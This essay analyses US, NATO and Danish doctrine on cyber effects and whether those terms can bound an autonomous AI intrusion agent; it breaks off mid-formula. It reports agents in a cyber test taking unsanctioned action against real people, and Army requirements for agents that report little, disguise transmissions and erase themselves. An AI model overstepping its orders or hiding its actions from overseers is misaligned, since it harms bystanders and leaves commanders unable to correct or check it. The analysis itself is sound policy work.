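# Military cyber effects (deny, degrade, disrupt, destroy) and the actions an AI agent may take

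## How cyber attacks are ordered, and what an AI intrusion agent is

A military cyber effect is a change that an attacker causes, through computer networks, in what a target can do or what its users can rely on. For example, an attack might stop a depot from taking supply orders or make a radar crew's screens show aircraft that do not exist. Armed forces tend to order such attacks by naming the effect and leaving the technique to specialists. In the United States, the usual terms are deny, degrade, disrupt, destroy and manipulate. A cyber unit might receive an instruction to keep the depot's ordering system out of use from midnight until noon.

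Such an instruction is an effect order. It specifies a result for a target function, meaning a service or capacity (here, taking supply orders), and leaves the means open. Until recently, people chose the means. AI models can now break into fairly well-defended test networks without help, and in 2026 the US Army sought a contractor to build AI agents that would break into adversaries' networks. Someone then has to decide what such an agent may do under an effect order. One obvious approach is to translate the effect into a permitted-action list, which sets out the broad classes of act open to the agent, such as suspending a service or erasing data, with conditions on each. It is far from clear that the effect words are precise enough for that.

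The terms "deny", "degrade", "disrupt" and "destroy" come from American military doctrine, much of which is public. The main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (Joint Publication 3-12, 2018), an unclassified manual with a classified appendix. Doctrine is guidance on how forces should plan and fight, and commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else. The authority to attack comes from law, orders and the Secretary of Defense's policies, not from doctrine.

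### From a commander's intent to a mission order

Under US doctrine, a cyber attack begins with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. Officers write it so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits events. The manual reprints something close to one from a February 2016 news conference, at which General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the campaign against Islamic State. The aim was to isolate the group physically and virtually, and to limit its ability to communicate and to command its forces. An operator learns from this why the work matters, but not which server to target or whether slowing a network would be enough.

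The commanders who run US operations in a region or a function then choose the effects, timing and tempo they want, and their staffs look for targets that would produce those effects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that planners start from the commander's objectives, not from whatever tool is ready. Specialised cyber headquarters advise on what is feasible, and later plan and carry out the mission.

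Rules of engagement are directives that narrow the choice by setting out when, against whom and within what limits a force may act. In cyber operations, they may confine a unit to actions likely to have little or no incidental effect on people or objects that are not lawful military targets (collateral effect).

A mission order gives the unit its authority. It can be an execute order, an operation order, a tasking order or a spoken command. Standing orders cover most of the routine work of protecting the US military's own networks, but each operation in foreign networks needs its own mission authority. Before such an operation goes ahead, planners have to gather enough intelligence to define the target, gain access to it, confirm who may approve what, coordinate with other agencies and check that the chosen capability suits the target.

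The Joint Chiefs also ask for orders that make operators' "constraints, restraints, and authorities" clear. In US planning language, a constraint is something the unit must do and a restraint is something it must not do. So a good effect order already contains a purpose, a result and some prohibitions, all of which a permitted-action list would need, but it does not normally contain the actions themselves.

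### Exploitation, attack and a definition by effect

A US unit operating in a foreign network can conduct cyberspace exploitation or cyberspace attack. Exploitation covers gaining access, moving around, collecting information, mapping the network, finding its weaknesses and positioning capabilities for later use. An attack creates noticeable denial in cyberspace, or manipulates information in a way that leads to denial in the physical world. Exploitation often depends on staying hidden, but users eventually notice an attack because they lose something they had.

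Cyber exploitation and cyber attack are distinguished by their effects, not their techniques. A unit that enters a network, studies it for months and leaves software there that could halt it has so far only exploited the network. If the unit then activates the software and users lose service, that is an attack, even though the people, access and software have not changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that cyberspace actions are "defined exclusively by the types of effects they create".

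Under American doctrine, whether a cyber operation counts as offensive or defensive depends only on the intent of the authority that ordered it, not on the forces, tools or actions the unit uses. Each operation therefore has one label for its purpose and another for its results, and neither describes what an operator does at a machine.

Defining an attack by its effect lets a commander approve it without understanding how it works, and the approval still makes sense if the adversary changes software the week before. The definition also works for an opponent's activity, where analysts usually have to guess at intent. US analysts use the vague term "malicious cyberspace activity" for what they find in their own networks, and can call it an attack once they see that it has caused noticeable denial.

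The drawback is that the label depends on the action's effects, which have not happened yet when the operator has to decide. Suppose an operator means only to copy files from a fragile old server, and the server crashes. Exploitation covers only actions that do not create attack effects, so on a literal reading the operator has carried out an attack, possibly without authority for one. To know whether an order permits an action, the operator therefore has to predict what the action will do. Human teams base these predictions on experience and reconnaissance, and they can consult a lawyer. An AI agent would have to make such a prediction at every step of an operation.

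### What an AI intrusion agent is

An AI intrusion agent is an AI model that uses software tools and chooses its own steps inside a network it has entered without the owner's permission. The model is typically a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can write both prose and instructions for other software. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program makes it an agent by connecting that text to tools and running the model and tools in a loop.

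The agent works in a loop. The model reads a goal and a description of the available tools, then writes out an action. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to a running record. The model reads the goal and the record together and picks another action, and so on until it judges the goal met, its budget runs out or somebody stops it. In the depot example, an agent told to keep the ordering system out of use until noon might begin by gathering information, find that a second machine takes over whenever the first one fails, and change its approach. That change would come from the goal, the model's training and what the agent found, rather than from instructions written beforehand.

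A human team also looks, acts and looks again. It differs from an AI agent mostly in the context in which it carries out an order. Officers and operators have read the commander's intent and know much that the order leaves out, so they would probably not need a written rule to know that the depot's fire alarms are off limits. They can ask when the wording is unclear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect commanders, planners and operators to consult legal counsel during both planning and execution, and each team member is personally accountable for their actions. A capable model may well infer much of the order's unstated purpose, but the commander has less reason to rely on that inference and nobody to hold to account if it is wrong.

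An AI intrusion agent can also be compared with a fixed program, whose author decides its steps in advance. Existing US procedures seem designed for this kind of cyber weapon. The developer is supposed to document the conditions the program is expected to encounter, which can be as broad as a type of operating system or as narrow as the serial number of one piece of hardware. Evaluators then test the program against a technical assurance standard. If intelligence cannot confirm that the target matches the documented conditions, planners treat that uncertainty as added risk. This approach works because a fixed program does much the same thing whenever the conditions are the same.

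Other things being equal, the Joint Chiefs prefer capabilities that depend little on conditions at the target. An AI agent looks close to ideal by that measure, since it can adapt to machines its makers never saw. But the Joint Chiefs also require that a capability reliably create the intended effect. An agent's adaptability makes this harder to show, because testers cannot list what it will do on the adversary's networks, even after seeing what it did on their own.

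Agents of this sort have become much more capable within a year. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had compromised the British government testing body's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. In April, the best model on a much easier 32-step simulation had finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the December runs took place with the models' cyber safeguards off, no security team watching and a setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. It puts that model's quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. In doctrinal terms, though, compromising a network is largely exploitation, so the result is strong evidence that agents can get in but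 little evidence about whether they could hold an effect to the level and duration in an order.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army is already trying to buy an agent for this work. ECHOTRIBBLE, officially the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool, is a programme of Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations. The command's technology centre manages it jointly with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia. Public information about the programme comes partly from the nonprofit's website and partly from leaked documents, and the two sources are worth distinguishing.

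*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reviews the public material on the project. At an event in Augusta on 24 June, the organisers described a tool that would move through infrastructure on its own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". According to their event page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work in contested, cloud-based and air-gapped systems (those with no connection to outside networks). One slide shows the software arriving on a laptop, finding nearby devices and copying itself in versions suited to each. Companies sent in 65 white papers. Five companies presented to an assessment team between 6 and 8 October, and the team picked one bid, from an unnamed company.

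The slides also listed a prototype date of around 23 November 2026, which they described as about six months after the start of work. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the schedule, because the statement of work and the contract were still to come when the organisers chose the bid in October, and six months from then is spring 2027. News coverage up to early December seems not to mention a delivered prototype, but this is weak evidence about whether one was delivered, since neither the Army nor its contractor would have much reason to announce it.

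The leaked documents, which Biddle (2026) obtained for the Intercept article *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, give more detail on the programme's purpose and method. A question-and-answer paper for vendors lists offensive missions as the main focus. According to the summary in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Markovic, 2026), the agents should report back to the Army as little as possible, disguise any outside transmissions they must make, and destroy themselves when their work is finished, ideally before the victim notices them. Operators can set triggers at the outset that determine what the agents attack and where.

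The same paper, as Stanciuc quotes it, says "neutralizing" a target could cover "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". This is very loose wording for an effect order. "Completely" describes how much of a function the target loses and "temporarily" describes for how long, so a total shutdown from midnight until noon would be both. Markovic paraphrases "completely" as "permanently", which is a natural guess at what the Army meant but would make the order far more serious. Deleting a threat from a target could mean wiping out an adversary's system, or it could mean removing hostile software from a machine the Army wants to keep running. A human team would ask its superiors which was meant, but an agent built to stay silent would have to decide alone unless its operators settled the question before launch.

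The programme's critics include David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal whose organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. He told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have already knowingly attacked things that were not their targets. There are documented cases of agents exceeding their limits. In one, described in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Other experts who spoke to The Intercept worried that an agent might pass through a water utility or a small business on its way to a military target. US doctrine already counts entry into such intermediate networks as exploitation, but using agents adds a new problem, because nobody may be watching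 when the agent chooses its route.

### What the Army says its agents do now

The Army's public account of its current practice is much more cautious. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in August 2026 that a small team called Task Force Lexington had been building agents since April for specific jobs, including data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that 17 agent-based elements were searching the US military's own network every day by then. Eubank said that humans remained responsible for all risk: "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." In military usage, assuming risk means deciding that a possible harm is worth accepting and answering for that decision.

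By October, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the task force had mapped out a whole defensive team of agents. The agents train in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, before they work on the Army's live network. Human operators check their work and retrain them before moving to the next task. General Eubank said that none had strayed so far and that the command meant to loosen the guardrails gradually as the agents learned.

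Eubank's assurance and the ECHOTRIBBLE requirements do not contradict each other, because the assurance is about agents at work in 2026, mostly on the Army's own network as far as is known, while the requirements describe a weapon that may not exist yet. But the task force's method depends on a person reviewing the agent's work between tasks, and an agent that seldom reports and then erases itself may leave nothing to review. A human would still assume the risk, but would have to do so before launch, based on the test results and the wording of the order.

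## What deny, degrade, disrupt, destroy and manipulate mean

Effect orders depend on a few verbs, and American officers used "deny", "degrade", "disrupt" and "destroy" for years without agreed definitions. The definitions that the Joint Chiefs published in 2018 follow, in places word for word, *The Cyber Warfare Lexicon* (2009) from US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), which then had overall responsibility for military information operations. USSTRATCOM's network-warfare staff wrote the lexicon for the people who develop, test, plan and use cyber weapons.

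The staff thought the existing definitions were imprecise, contradictory or circular. One proposal defined "degrade" as a permanent impairment, partial or total, and "disrupt" as a temporary impairment of unspecified degree, so a computer that would never work again counted as degraded. USSTRATCOM feared that such definitions would lead planners to make operational errors. To avoid this, it described every effect by scope (which functions or people it reaches), level (how much of the function they lose) and time (when the effect starts and how long it lasts).

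### Denial and its three forms

For the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to deny a target function is to stop it working or keep its users from reaching it, "by a specified level for a specified time". An attacker can do this in three ways:

- To degrade a target is to deny part of it. The order gives the level as a percentage of capacity, and may also give a time.
- To disrupt a target is to deny all of it temporarily, normally between a stated start and a stated stop.
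- To destroy a target is to deny it "completely and irreparably", so that level and time both reach their maximum.

"Deny" therefore covers the other three terms. An order only to deny the depot's ordering system would not specify whether the system should run slowly, stop until noon or never run again. The three narrower terms also overlap, because the Joint Chiefs treat disruption as degradation at a level of 100 percent.

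The level is therefore the share lost, which is easy to mistake for the share that remains. Suppose the depot normally handles 600 orders an hour. An officer who writes "degrade the service to 40 percent" might want 240 orders an hour to get through, while a reader who takes 40 percent as the level of degradation would let through 360. USSTRATCOM's sample orders avoid this ambiguity with the word "by". One calls for cutting the traffic through a communications tower by 75 percent for three hours from 06:30.

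The definitions changed only in detail between 2009 and 2018, except for those of "destroy" and "manipulate". For example, USSTRATCOM expected an order to "normally" state the level of degradation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff required this in their 2013 edition.

The lexicon illustrates these terms with a bridge. An attacker can disrupt traffic by disabling vehicles so that they block the road, degrade the structure so that it carries only light vehicles and people on foot, or destroy it. An order can also combine effects, for instance by stopping all traffic for three hours and then admitting only vehicles under two tons. The effect also depends on scope. The weight limit degrades the bridge for traffic as a whole but closes it completely to tanks, which a commander who cares only about tanks would call a disruption. The Joint Chiefs kept level and time in their definitions but did not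 list scope as a separate variable, although the phrase "target function" partly covers it.

### Why "permanently" disappeared

In 2009, destroying a target meant denying it "permanently, completely, and irreparably". The Joint Chiefs kept all three adverbs in 2013. In 2018 they dropped "permanently" and explained that destruction is "scoped according to the span of a conflict", because an adversary with enough time and resources can restore many targets.

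The 2018 edit brought the definition into line with what USSTRATCOM had conceded nine years earlier in the discussion that accompanies its definitions. Its staff wrote that even the loss of a demolished bridge is only "effectively permanent," given how long the campaign lasts and what rebuilding would take. They left mission planners to decide how much denial, and for how long, would amount to destruction.

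The new wording suits computers better, since people can usually replace them, but it makes the label depend on the length of the war. If a network takes six weeks to rebuild, an attack on it achieves destruction in a one-month war and something closer to disruption in a one-year war. The officer who orders the attack does not know how long the war will last. The new wording also keeps the word "irreparably" beside a statement that repair is often possible. Presumably the word now means beyond repair before the fighting ends.

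The 2018 text may no longer be current. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* reported that the Joint Staff issued a revision in December 2022, which is unclassified but available only to people with Defense Department access cards. DefenseScoop saw a copy and quoted passages on operations that need forces close to the target, but none of the five definitions. No newer public edition seems to have appeared, so outsiders cannot tell whether the definitions have changed.

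### Putting numbers on denial

USSTRATCOM wrote denial as a function of scope, level and time, D(s, l, t). This is really a checklist of what an order should state. For a service with countable output, one can turn it into something to calculate with. Let c₀ be the service's normal capacity and c(t) its capacity at time t. Then denial at time t is

D(t) = 1 − c(t)/c₀

D is 0 when the service works normally and 1 when it has stopped. Degradation means that D is at a stated value above 0. Disruption means that D is 1 from the start time to the stop time and then falls. Destruction means that D is 1 from the attack to the end of the conflict and the adversary cannot lower it sooner.

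Suppose the depot is working at its full capacity of 600 orders an hour, and an attacker degrades it by 40 percent for six hours. It loses 600 × 0.4 × 6 = 1,440 orders. If the attacker instead stops it completely for 2.4 hours, it loses 600 × 2.4 = 1,440 orders. The adversary's loss is the same, but in the Joint Chiefs' vocabulary the first attack is a degradation and the second is a disruption.

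It is useful to keep "degrade" and "disrupt" as separate labels because a commander often cares about when capacity is lost as well as how much is lost in total. If a convoy leaves at noon and needs one urgent order filled first, a complete stop of the supply system from ten o'clock would prevent the order from being filled, while a slowdown through the morning probably would not.

The labels do not form a scale of severity. The depot loses 43,200 orders in a 10 percent degradation that lasts 30 days, thirty times as many as in the 2.4-hour disruption. Degradation can also be permanent. An attack that irreparably ruins 40 percent of the depot's capacity is still a degradation because the damage is partial, and the family has no separate word for partial damage that can't be repaired. An agent or a lawyer who reads "degrade" as milder than "disrupt" is therefore relying on ordinary English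 rather than the definition.

The sums above assume the depot is busy. If it receives only 300 orders an hour, a 40 percent cut still leaves it able to handle 360, so no orders are delayed. The complete stop would still delay 720 orders, though the depot could clear them afterwards with its spare capacity. The Joint Chiefs measure the level of degradation as a percentage of capacity, but a commander is more likely to care about how much it affects actual use.

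D(t) also doesn't show why the target had more or less capacity at a given moment, only how much it had. An attacker who locks a system for a whole war but could unlock it at any time produces the same curve as one who ruins it, so only the word "irreparably" distinguishes the two.

### Two awkward cases

If an attacker stops a service for the first half of every hour, D measured each minute switches between 1 and 0, which makes the attack a series of disruptions. Averaged over an hour, D is 0.5, which makes the attack a steady degradation of 50 percent. The Joint Chiefs don't specify an averaging period, so both labels fit.

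USSTRATCOM seems to have preferred the finer scale. Another of its sample orders is to disrupt internet service at a café from 21:30 to 21:45 on each of three days. Averaged over the three days, that is a degradation of about 1 percent, a useless description of an order presumably meant to cut service during those particular fifteen minutes. But the finer scale can mislead too. If each order at the depot needs 40 minutes of uninterrupted processing, a stop in every half-hour means that no order is ever finished, so the target function is entirely lost even though the system is up half the time. The military order therefore needs to specify what counts as output and over what period to measure it.

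The other case is a service that runs perfectly but that users cannot reach because the attacker has cut their connection to it. An engineer in the server room would put D at 0, while the depot's customers would put it at 1. Under the definitions, the customers are clearly right, because denial covers access and availability as well as operation.

The right term is less clear when only some customers lose access. Suppose ten units each send the depot 60 orders an hour, and an attack stops four of them from reaching it. The attack has degraded the depot's service by 40 percent, disrupted access for the four units, and left the other six unaffected. All three descriptions are correct and differ only in scope, which the Joint Chiefs left out of their list of variables. USSTRATCOM also recommended being precise about what the attacker hit. Its staff noted that when an attacker isolates a target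 by denying a link to it, planners should describe an attack on the link with cascading effects on the target. This matters because other people may be using the link.

### Manipulation

The lexicon defines "manipulate" as attacking by controlling or changing a target's functions in a way that supports the commander's objectives. Denial keeps adversaries from using their own resources, whereas manipulation uses those resources for the attacker's purposes, and the adversary may not notice. USSTRATCOM considered manipulation as important as denial and potentially more effective in combat. Its staff also complained that existing doctrine treated manipulation as part of deception, when deception is only one way to manipulate. Other ways include falsifying data and posing as a trusted source.

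No edition attaches a level or a duration to manipulation. A denial term and "manipulate" can both apply to the same operation, because the denial terms describe what the adversary loses and "manipulate" describes the attacker's method. USSTRATCOM's staff pointed out that a commander could also close the bridge by putting up signs at both ends saying it was mined. If drivers believed the signs, D would equal 1 with the bridge untouched, and the operation would be both a manipulation and a disruption.

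So an order to "manipulate the depot's records" names a broad class of action where a reader would expect an effect. Whoever writes the order can fix this by adding the intended result, for example that a third of deliveries should go to the wrong place for a week. Without that, an agent can't tell from the order how much falsification is enough.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff have also narrowed the term "manipulate". In 2009, it covered any change to a target's functions that helped the commander, whether or not it harmed the target. In 2013, they kept a similarly broad definition but counted manipulation as cyberspace attack when it led to hidden or physical denial. In 2018, they dropped hidden denial and changed the definition itself to require that manipulation create physical denial effects.

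Suppose an intruder alters a report in a foreign ministry's files so that the minister misjudges an offer. Under the 2018 text this is not an attack, because no service stops and nothing fails in the physical world. Anything short of attack in a foreign network is exploitation, so forging the report falls into the same category as reading it. The Joint Chiefs may not have intended this, and officers would probably treat the forgery as needing its own approval. But an agent whose order permits exploitation and forbids attack could read the definitions literally and conclude that forgery is allowed.

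### Stuxnet and "noticeable" denial

Stuxnet, the US-Israeli cyber operation against Iran's uranium enrichment programme, is hard to classify with these terms. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024) says that its main goal was apparently to destroy war-related infrastructure, but that undermining the Iranians' trust in their own work was a key component. One participant told the journalist David Sanger that the centrifuge failures were supposed to "make them feel they were stupid". The Iranians fired people, and when a few centrifuges failed, they shut down whole stands of 164 linked machines to check them all for sabotage.

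The right label depends on where one draws the boundary of the target. A centrifuge that broke beyond repair was destroyed. If, say, four of the 164 machines in a stand broke, the stand was degraded by 2.4 percent. When the Iranian engineers shut the stand down, they disrupted it themselves, because it was completely denied until they restarted it. The operation also fits the 2018 account of manipulation, in which a network can seem to work normally until physical effects reveal the attacker. None of the five terms covers the damage to the engineers' confidence, although according to the participant, this was part of the intent and caused much of the lost production.

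Stuxnet is also relevant to the word "noticeable". In 2013, the Joint Chiefs said that cyberspace attack creates denial effects in cyberspace. In 2018, they changed this to "noticeable" denial effects and added that an attack will become apparent "either immediately or eventually".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not explain the new word, but it may be meant to set a threshold. An intruder's software uses a little of the computer's processing power, so D rises slightly above 0 as soon as the intruder arrives. Without a threshold, almost all exploitation would technically count as attack.

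It is a poor threshold, though, because it depends on the victim. With a 3 percent slowdown, the busy depot handles 18 fewer orders an hour. A manager who monitors the system closely would see this, but a careless one might never notice, so the same action would be an attack on one depot and exploitation of the other. The word "eventually" also sets no limit on how late the discovery can come. If an attacker disables a spare server that nobody has switched on for years, the owner will notice the denial only when the main server fails.

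Users may also see the symptom without recognising it as a loss. The Royal Danish Defence College's *Joint Doctrine for Military Cyberspace Operations* (2019) gives the example of a radar monitor that shows an empty sky, either because the sky is empty or because the radar is not working. The most natural reading of the 2018 text is that the victim must be able to notice the loss but need not realise that anyone caused it. Stuxnet would meet that requirement even if the Iranians had blamed every failure on bad manufacturing. It might not have to meet it, since "noticeable" grammatically applies only to denial in cyberspace and not to physical denial caused by manipulation.

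### How the US Army and allied forces use the terms

Even within the US military, not everyone uses the joint definitions. In the U.S. Army's *FM 3-12* (2017), its field manual on cyberspace and electronic warfare, the Army reprinted them and then explained that its own commanders treat the terms as "separate effects rather than a subset of deny". It also glossed them more loosely:

- To degrade is to use nonlethal or temporary means to make an adversary's command systems or information collection less effective. The Army mentions no percentage.
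- To disrupt is to upset an enemy's formation or tempo, or interrupt its timetable. This comes from ground combat, and it does not require a complete stop.
- To destroy a system is to damage it so badly that it cannot work again without being entirely rebuilt. One of the Army's cyber examples is making a system lose all its operating information.
- To deceive is a separate effect from manipulating. The Army's example is an altered message that sends enemy troops to the wrong assembly point.

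Suppose a brigade asks for a cyber attack to disrupt an enemy's supply system. Slowing the system by 40 percent could well upset the enemy's timetable, which is enough to meet the Army's definition of "disrupt". But a joint cyber unit would read the request as a demand for a total stop. To avoid this confusion, the Army told units at corps level and below to use the joint terms in any request to a joint organisation. The rule is sensible but easy to forget, because the Army and joint vocabularies use the same words.

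Allied definitions differ in other ways. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) lists ten effects, half of them mainly defensive, and the Danish doctrine has a similar list, grouped differently. The table compares them with the American definitions.

| Term | Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018 | NATO, 2020 | Royal Danish Defence College, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Parent of degrade, disrupt and destroy | No entry of its own, though the other definitions use the verb | Parent of the same three |
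| Degrade | Level is a percentage of capacity, which the order states | Reduced capacity "and/or performance"; the order normally states the level | Reduced ability to use one's own systems; no percentage |
| Disrupt | Complete but temporary; start and stop normally stated | Almost identical to the American definition | Within fixed periods; no mention of completeness |
| Destroy | Complete and irreparable, within the span of a conflict | Complete and irreparable, with maximum outage and damage; no reference to a conflict | Complete and permanent; "not reversible" |
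| Manipulate | Control or change information or systems to create physical denial | Control, change or compromise the integrity of information or systems to support the commander's objectives | Two kinds: infiltrate (transfer data or code into a system) and modify |
| Taking information | Exploitation, not attack | An effect, "exfiltrate" | An effect, "exfiltrate" |

Some of these differences are probably just a matter of drafting. For instance, the Danish entry for "disrupt" defines the word with itself, one of the faults USSTRATCOM set out to remove. The differences over access seem more serious. An American officer would call leaving a dormant program in an adversary's network exploitation, while a Danish officer would call it infiltration, which is a form of manipulation. Under Danish doctrine, an operation also cannot affect an adversary's part of cyberspace without using force, so an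 operation that changes it is offensive by definition.

"Destroy" also has a stricter meaning outside the United States. A Danish order to destroy a network requires a permanent loss, while an American one requires a loss that outlasts the war. NATO's "neutralise" means making malicious code permanently harmless, which is much narrower than "neutralizing" targets in the ECHOTRIBBLE papers.

Even in a shared NATO operation, members asked for "destruction" may produce different effects because they may define the term differently. The alliance relies on members to volunteer offensive cyber effects, and each contributing nation keeps command of the forces that produce them. The United States recorded a reservation that its personnel would use national doctrine wherever the alliance's text was out of step with NATO's higher-level publications. It objected in particular to several passages that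 it thought mischaracterised "effects" and "unintended effects". Danish forces likewise follow Danish doctrine where it conflicts with NATO's.

British usage is looser. *Cyber functions*, a chapter of the UK Ministry of Defence's introductory *Cyber Primer*, lists "defeat, deceive, degrade and deny" as ways to shape an adversary's capabilities but does not define them. The list omits "disrupt" and "destroy", although the chapter gives the destruction of computer hardware as an example of a physical effect. British officers can find stricter definitions in the NATO publication, which the UK has also issued. Unlike the American definitions, the chapter describes permanent or temporary effects as reducing an adversary's confidence in its networks and information "for a specific period", which treats lost confidence as a result that a commander might order and time.

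### The six Ds and other classifications

Civilian security specialists know a related list as the six Ds: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin introduced it in 2011 to describe what a defender can do to an intruder at each stage of an attack. Grant's *Detect, Deny, Degrade, Disrupt, Destroy, Deceive* (2023) traces the words to the 2006 US manual on information operations, which listed eleven verbs. The three researchers took six without defining them and left out exploit, influence, protect, restore and respond.

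Grant asked whether the six Ds also cover what an intruder does. He compared them with the verbs in three US military manuals and with 32 "strategic effect" terms in the Defense Department's dictionary, only one of which the dictionary defines. After merging synonyms and adding what seemed to be missing, he arrived at 19 verbs, which he defined using an ordinary English dictionary. He concluded that the six Ds apply to offensive operations but barely cover reconnaissance and do not cover location or movement, the timing and coordination of actions, control over a system, or the joining and splitting of systems. His additions include move, observe, identify, penetrate, seize, delay and synchronise.

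Grant says the choice of verbs is subjective. Several of the added verbs also describe steps toward an effect rather than effects themselves. Observing a network or moving through it does not deprive its users of anything, and the Joint Chiefs already classify such actions as exploitation. USSTRATCOM also used a broader list when it sorted cyber capabilities by intended effect in 2009, including access, information collection, control of deployed capabilities and "enabling" alongside denial and manipulation. The complaint about reconnaissance is therefore a weak criticism of the denial family, which was never meant to describe a whole intrusion. It is a fairer criticism of anyone who hopes to write an agent's permissions with those words alone, since they would not cover most of what an agent does in a network.

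The omission of "delay" is more interesting. Suppose an attacker makes every order reach the depot two hours late. No orders arrive for the first two hours, so D equals 1. The depot then handles 600 an hour as usual and D returns to 0, but every order is still two hours late. An army waiting for ammunition would regard this as a loss. The American definition of degradation, which uses a percentage of capacity, doesn't cover this loss, but NATO's phrase "and/or performance" would.

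*Cyber Effects in Warfare* instead sorts offensive cyber operations by when and where they happen (before hostilities, behind the lines or before a battle, and in battle) and by what the attacker intends. The five intentions are to exploit information, to attack information and networks, to attack trust in institutions or morale, to attack trust in military information or systems, and to defeat physical infrastructure or weapons. Most of the examples come from Russia's war in Ukraine. In late 2022, a Russian-aligned hacker claimed to have got into Delta, a Ukrainian battle-management system, and posted screenshots of troop positions.

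This scheme is less useful for writing orders because it gives no level or duration and depends on intentions that outsiders often cannot see. The article describes the categories as fuzzy and overlapping, and it found no clear example of an attack on trust in military systems during a battle. However, the scheme names the kind of harm that Stuxnet did to the Iranian engineers. Soldiers who have stopped trusting a planning system may go back to pencil and paper even though it is running perfectly. An engineer would put D at 0 and find nothing to repair, since the system works and anyone can reach it, but the soldiers might not use it again for months.

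## Reversible and irreversible effects

Locking a depot's ordering system for a whole war causes the same loss of service during the war as destroying it, but a locked system can be restored. A commander may want the depot working again after a ceasefire, or may want to offer to restore it as part of the ceasefire terms. Officers and analysts tend to call an effect that someone can undo "reversible" and to treat it as the milder option. But the word covers several different situations, and an AI agent would need to know which one its order refers to.

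### Where official texts use the word

Of the American definitions of "degrade", "disrupt" and "destroy", only the last two suggest whether an effect is reversible, and none uses the word "reversible". Disrupting a function means denying it "temporarily", so the denial ends, but the definition does not specify who ends it. Destroying it means denying it "irreparably", so nobody can repair it, at least until the war is over. The definition of "degrade" has neither adverb, so a degraded system may or may not recover.

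Under the heading "Reversibility of Effects", the planning chapter of the 2018 US manual sorts effects by how much control the attacking force has over their duration. Friendly forces can recall, recover or terminate an operator-reversible effect, but not a non-operator-reversible effect once they have launched it. Operator-reversible effects "may represent a lower risk of undesired consequences, including discovery or retaliation", while non-operator-reversible effects may carry more risk and need more coordination. In a later passage on assessment, the manual says that a cyber operation may be preferable if its effects are "temporary or reversible". The "or" suggests that the two words mean different things, but the manual does not explain the difference. The restricted 2022 revision may treat reversibility differently.

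USSTRATCOM's 2009 lexicon uses the word "reversible" only when discussing non-lethal weapons. It states that non-lethal effects "may be reversible" but can also kill people or destroy property. Danish doctrine is the exception in using the word to define a denial term, describing destruction as "not reversible".

Official usage therefore mixes up whether an effect ends, whether anyone can repair it, and whether the attacker can end it. The table applies these three tests to the depot.

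| What happens to the depot's records | Can the attacker restore them? | Can the depot? | US reversibility label | Likely denial term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker locks them and holds the only key; no backups | Yes | No | Operator reversible | Disrupt, if the attacker unlocks them |
| Attacker locks them; depot has backups | Yes | Yes | Operator reversible | Disrupt |
| Attacker erases them; depot has backups | No | Yes | Non-operator reversible | Disrupt |
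| Attacker erases them; no copies exist | No | No | Non-operator reversible | Destroy |

The American label depends on whether the attacker can reverse the effect, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to the victim. If an attacker erases records that the depot has backed up, the label puts the effect in the higher-risk group, together with permanent loss, because the attacker cannot restore them. Yet the depot might be running again by noon. Locking records that have no backup gets the safer label, although the depot will never see them again if the attacker keeps the key.

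The drafters also apply it to exploitation, where it has a limit, because an intruder who removes their software from a network still knows what is in the plans they copied.

### What an effect order would have to state

Suppose an order calls for "reversible disruption" of the ordering system. Whoever carries it out still needs to know:

- who must be able to restore the function: the attacker, the depot's staff or either
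- how much of it must come back
- how quickly, and counting from when
- whether someone has established this beforehand or is merely hoping.

It matters whether the attacker or the victim can reverse an effect. *Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, a 2026 conference paper by Easttom, lists an effect that proves "partial/reversible/unreliable" among the typical ways an operation fails. The paper treats reversibility as a defect, presumably because the victim can undo the effect, while the American manual treats it as an advantage because the attacker can end the effect.

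"Restore" is just as ambiguous, since it may refer to data, a service, equipment or people's lives. If the depot receives 300 orders an hour, made its last backup at 18:00 and loses its records at midnight, the backup returns all the data except the 1,800 orders from the last six hours. If an attacker had instead locked the records without damaging them, the attacker could give them all back.

Restoring a service is a separate task from recovering its data. Staff might reopen with no record of their orders, or have a complete copy of the records but nobody who knows how to reinstall the system. Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, points out that restoring programs and data takes time and trained people, whom a victim may not have.

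Even when the service is back at full capacity, its customers may have to wait. Suppose the depot can process c₀ orders an hour, customers go on sending a orders an hour throughout, and the stop lasts T hours. Then aT orders are waiting when the system restarts, and the depot clears them with its spare capacity, which takes

aT / (c₀ − a) hours.

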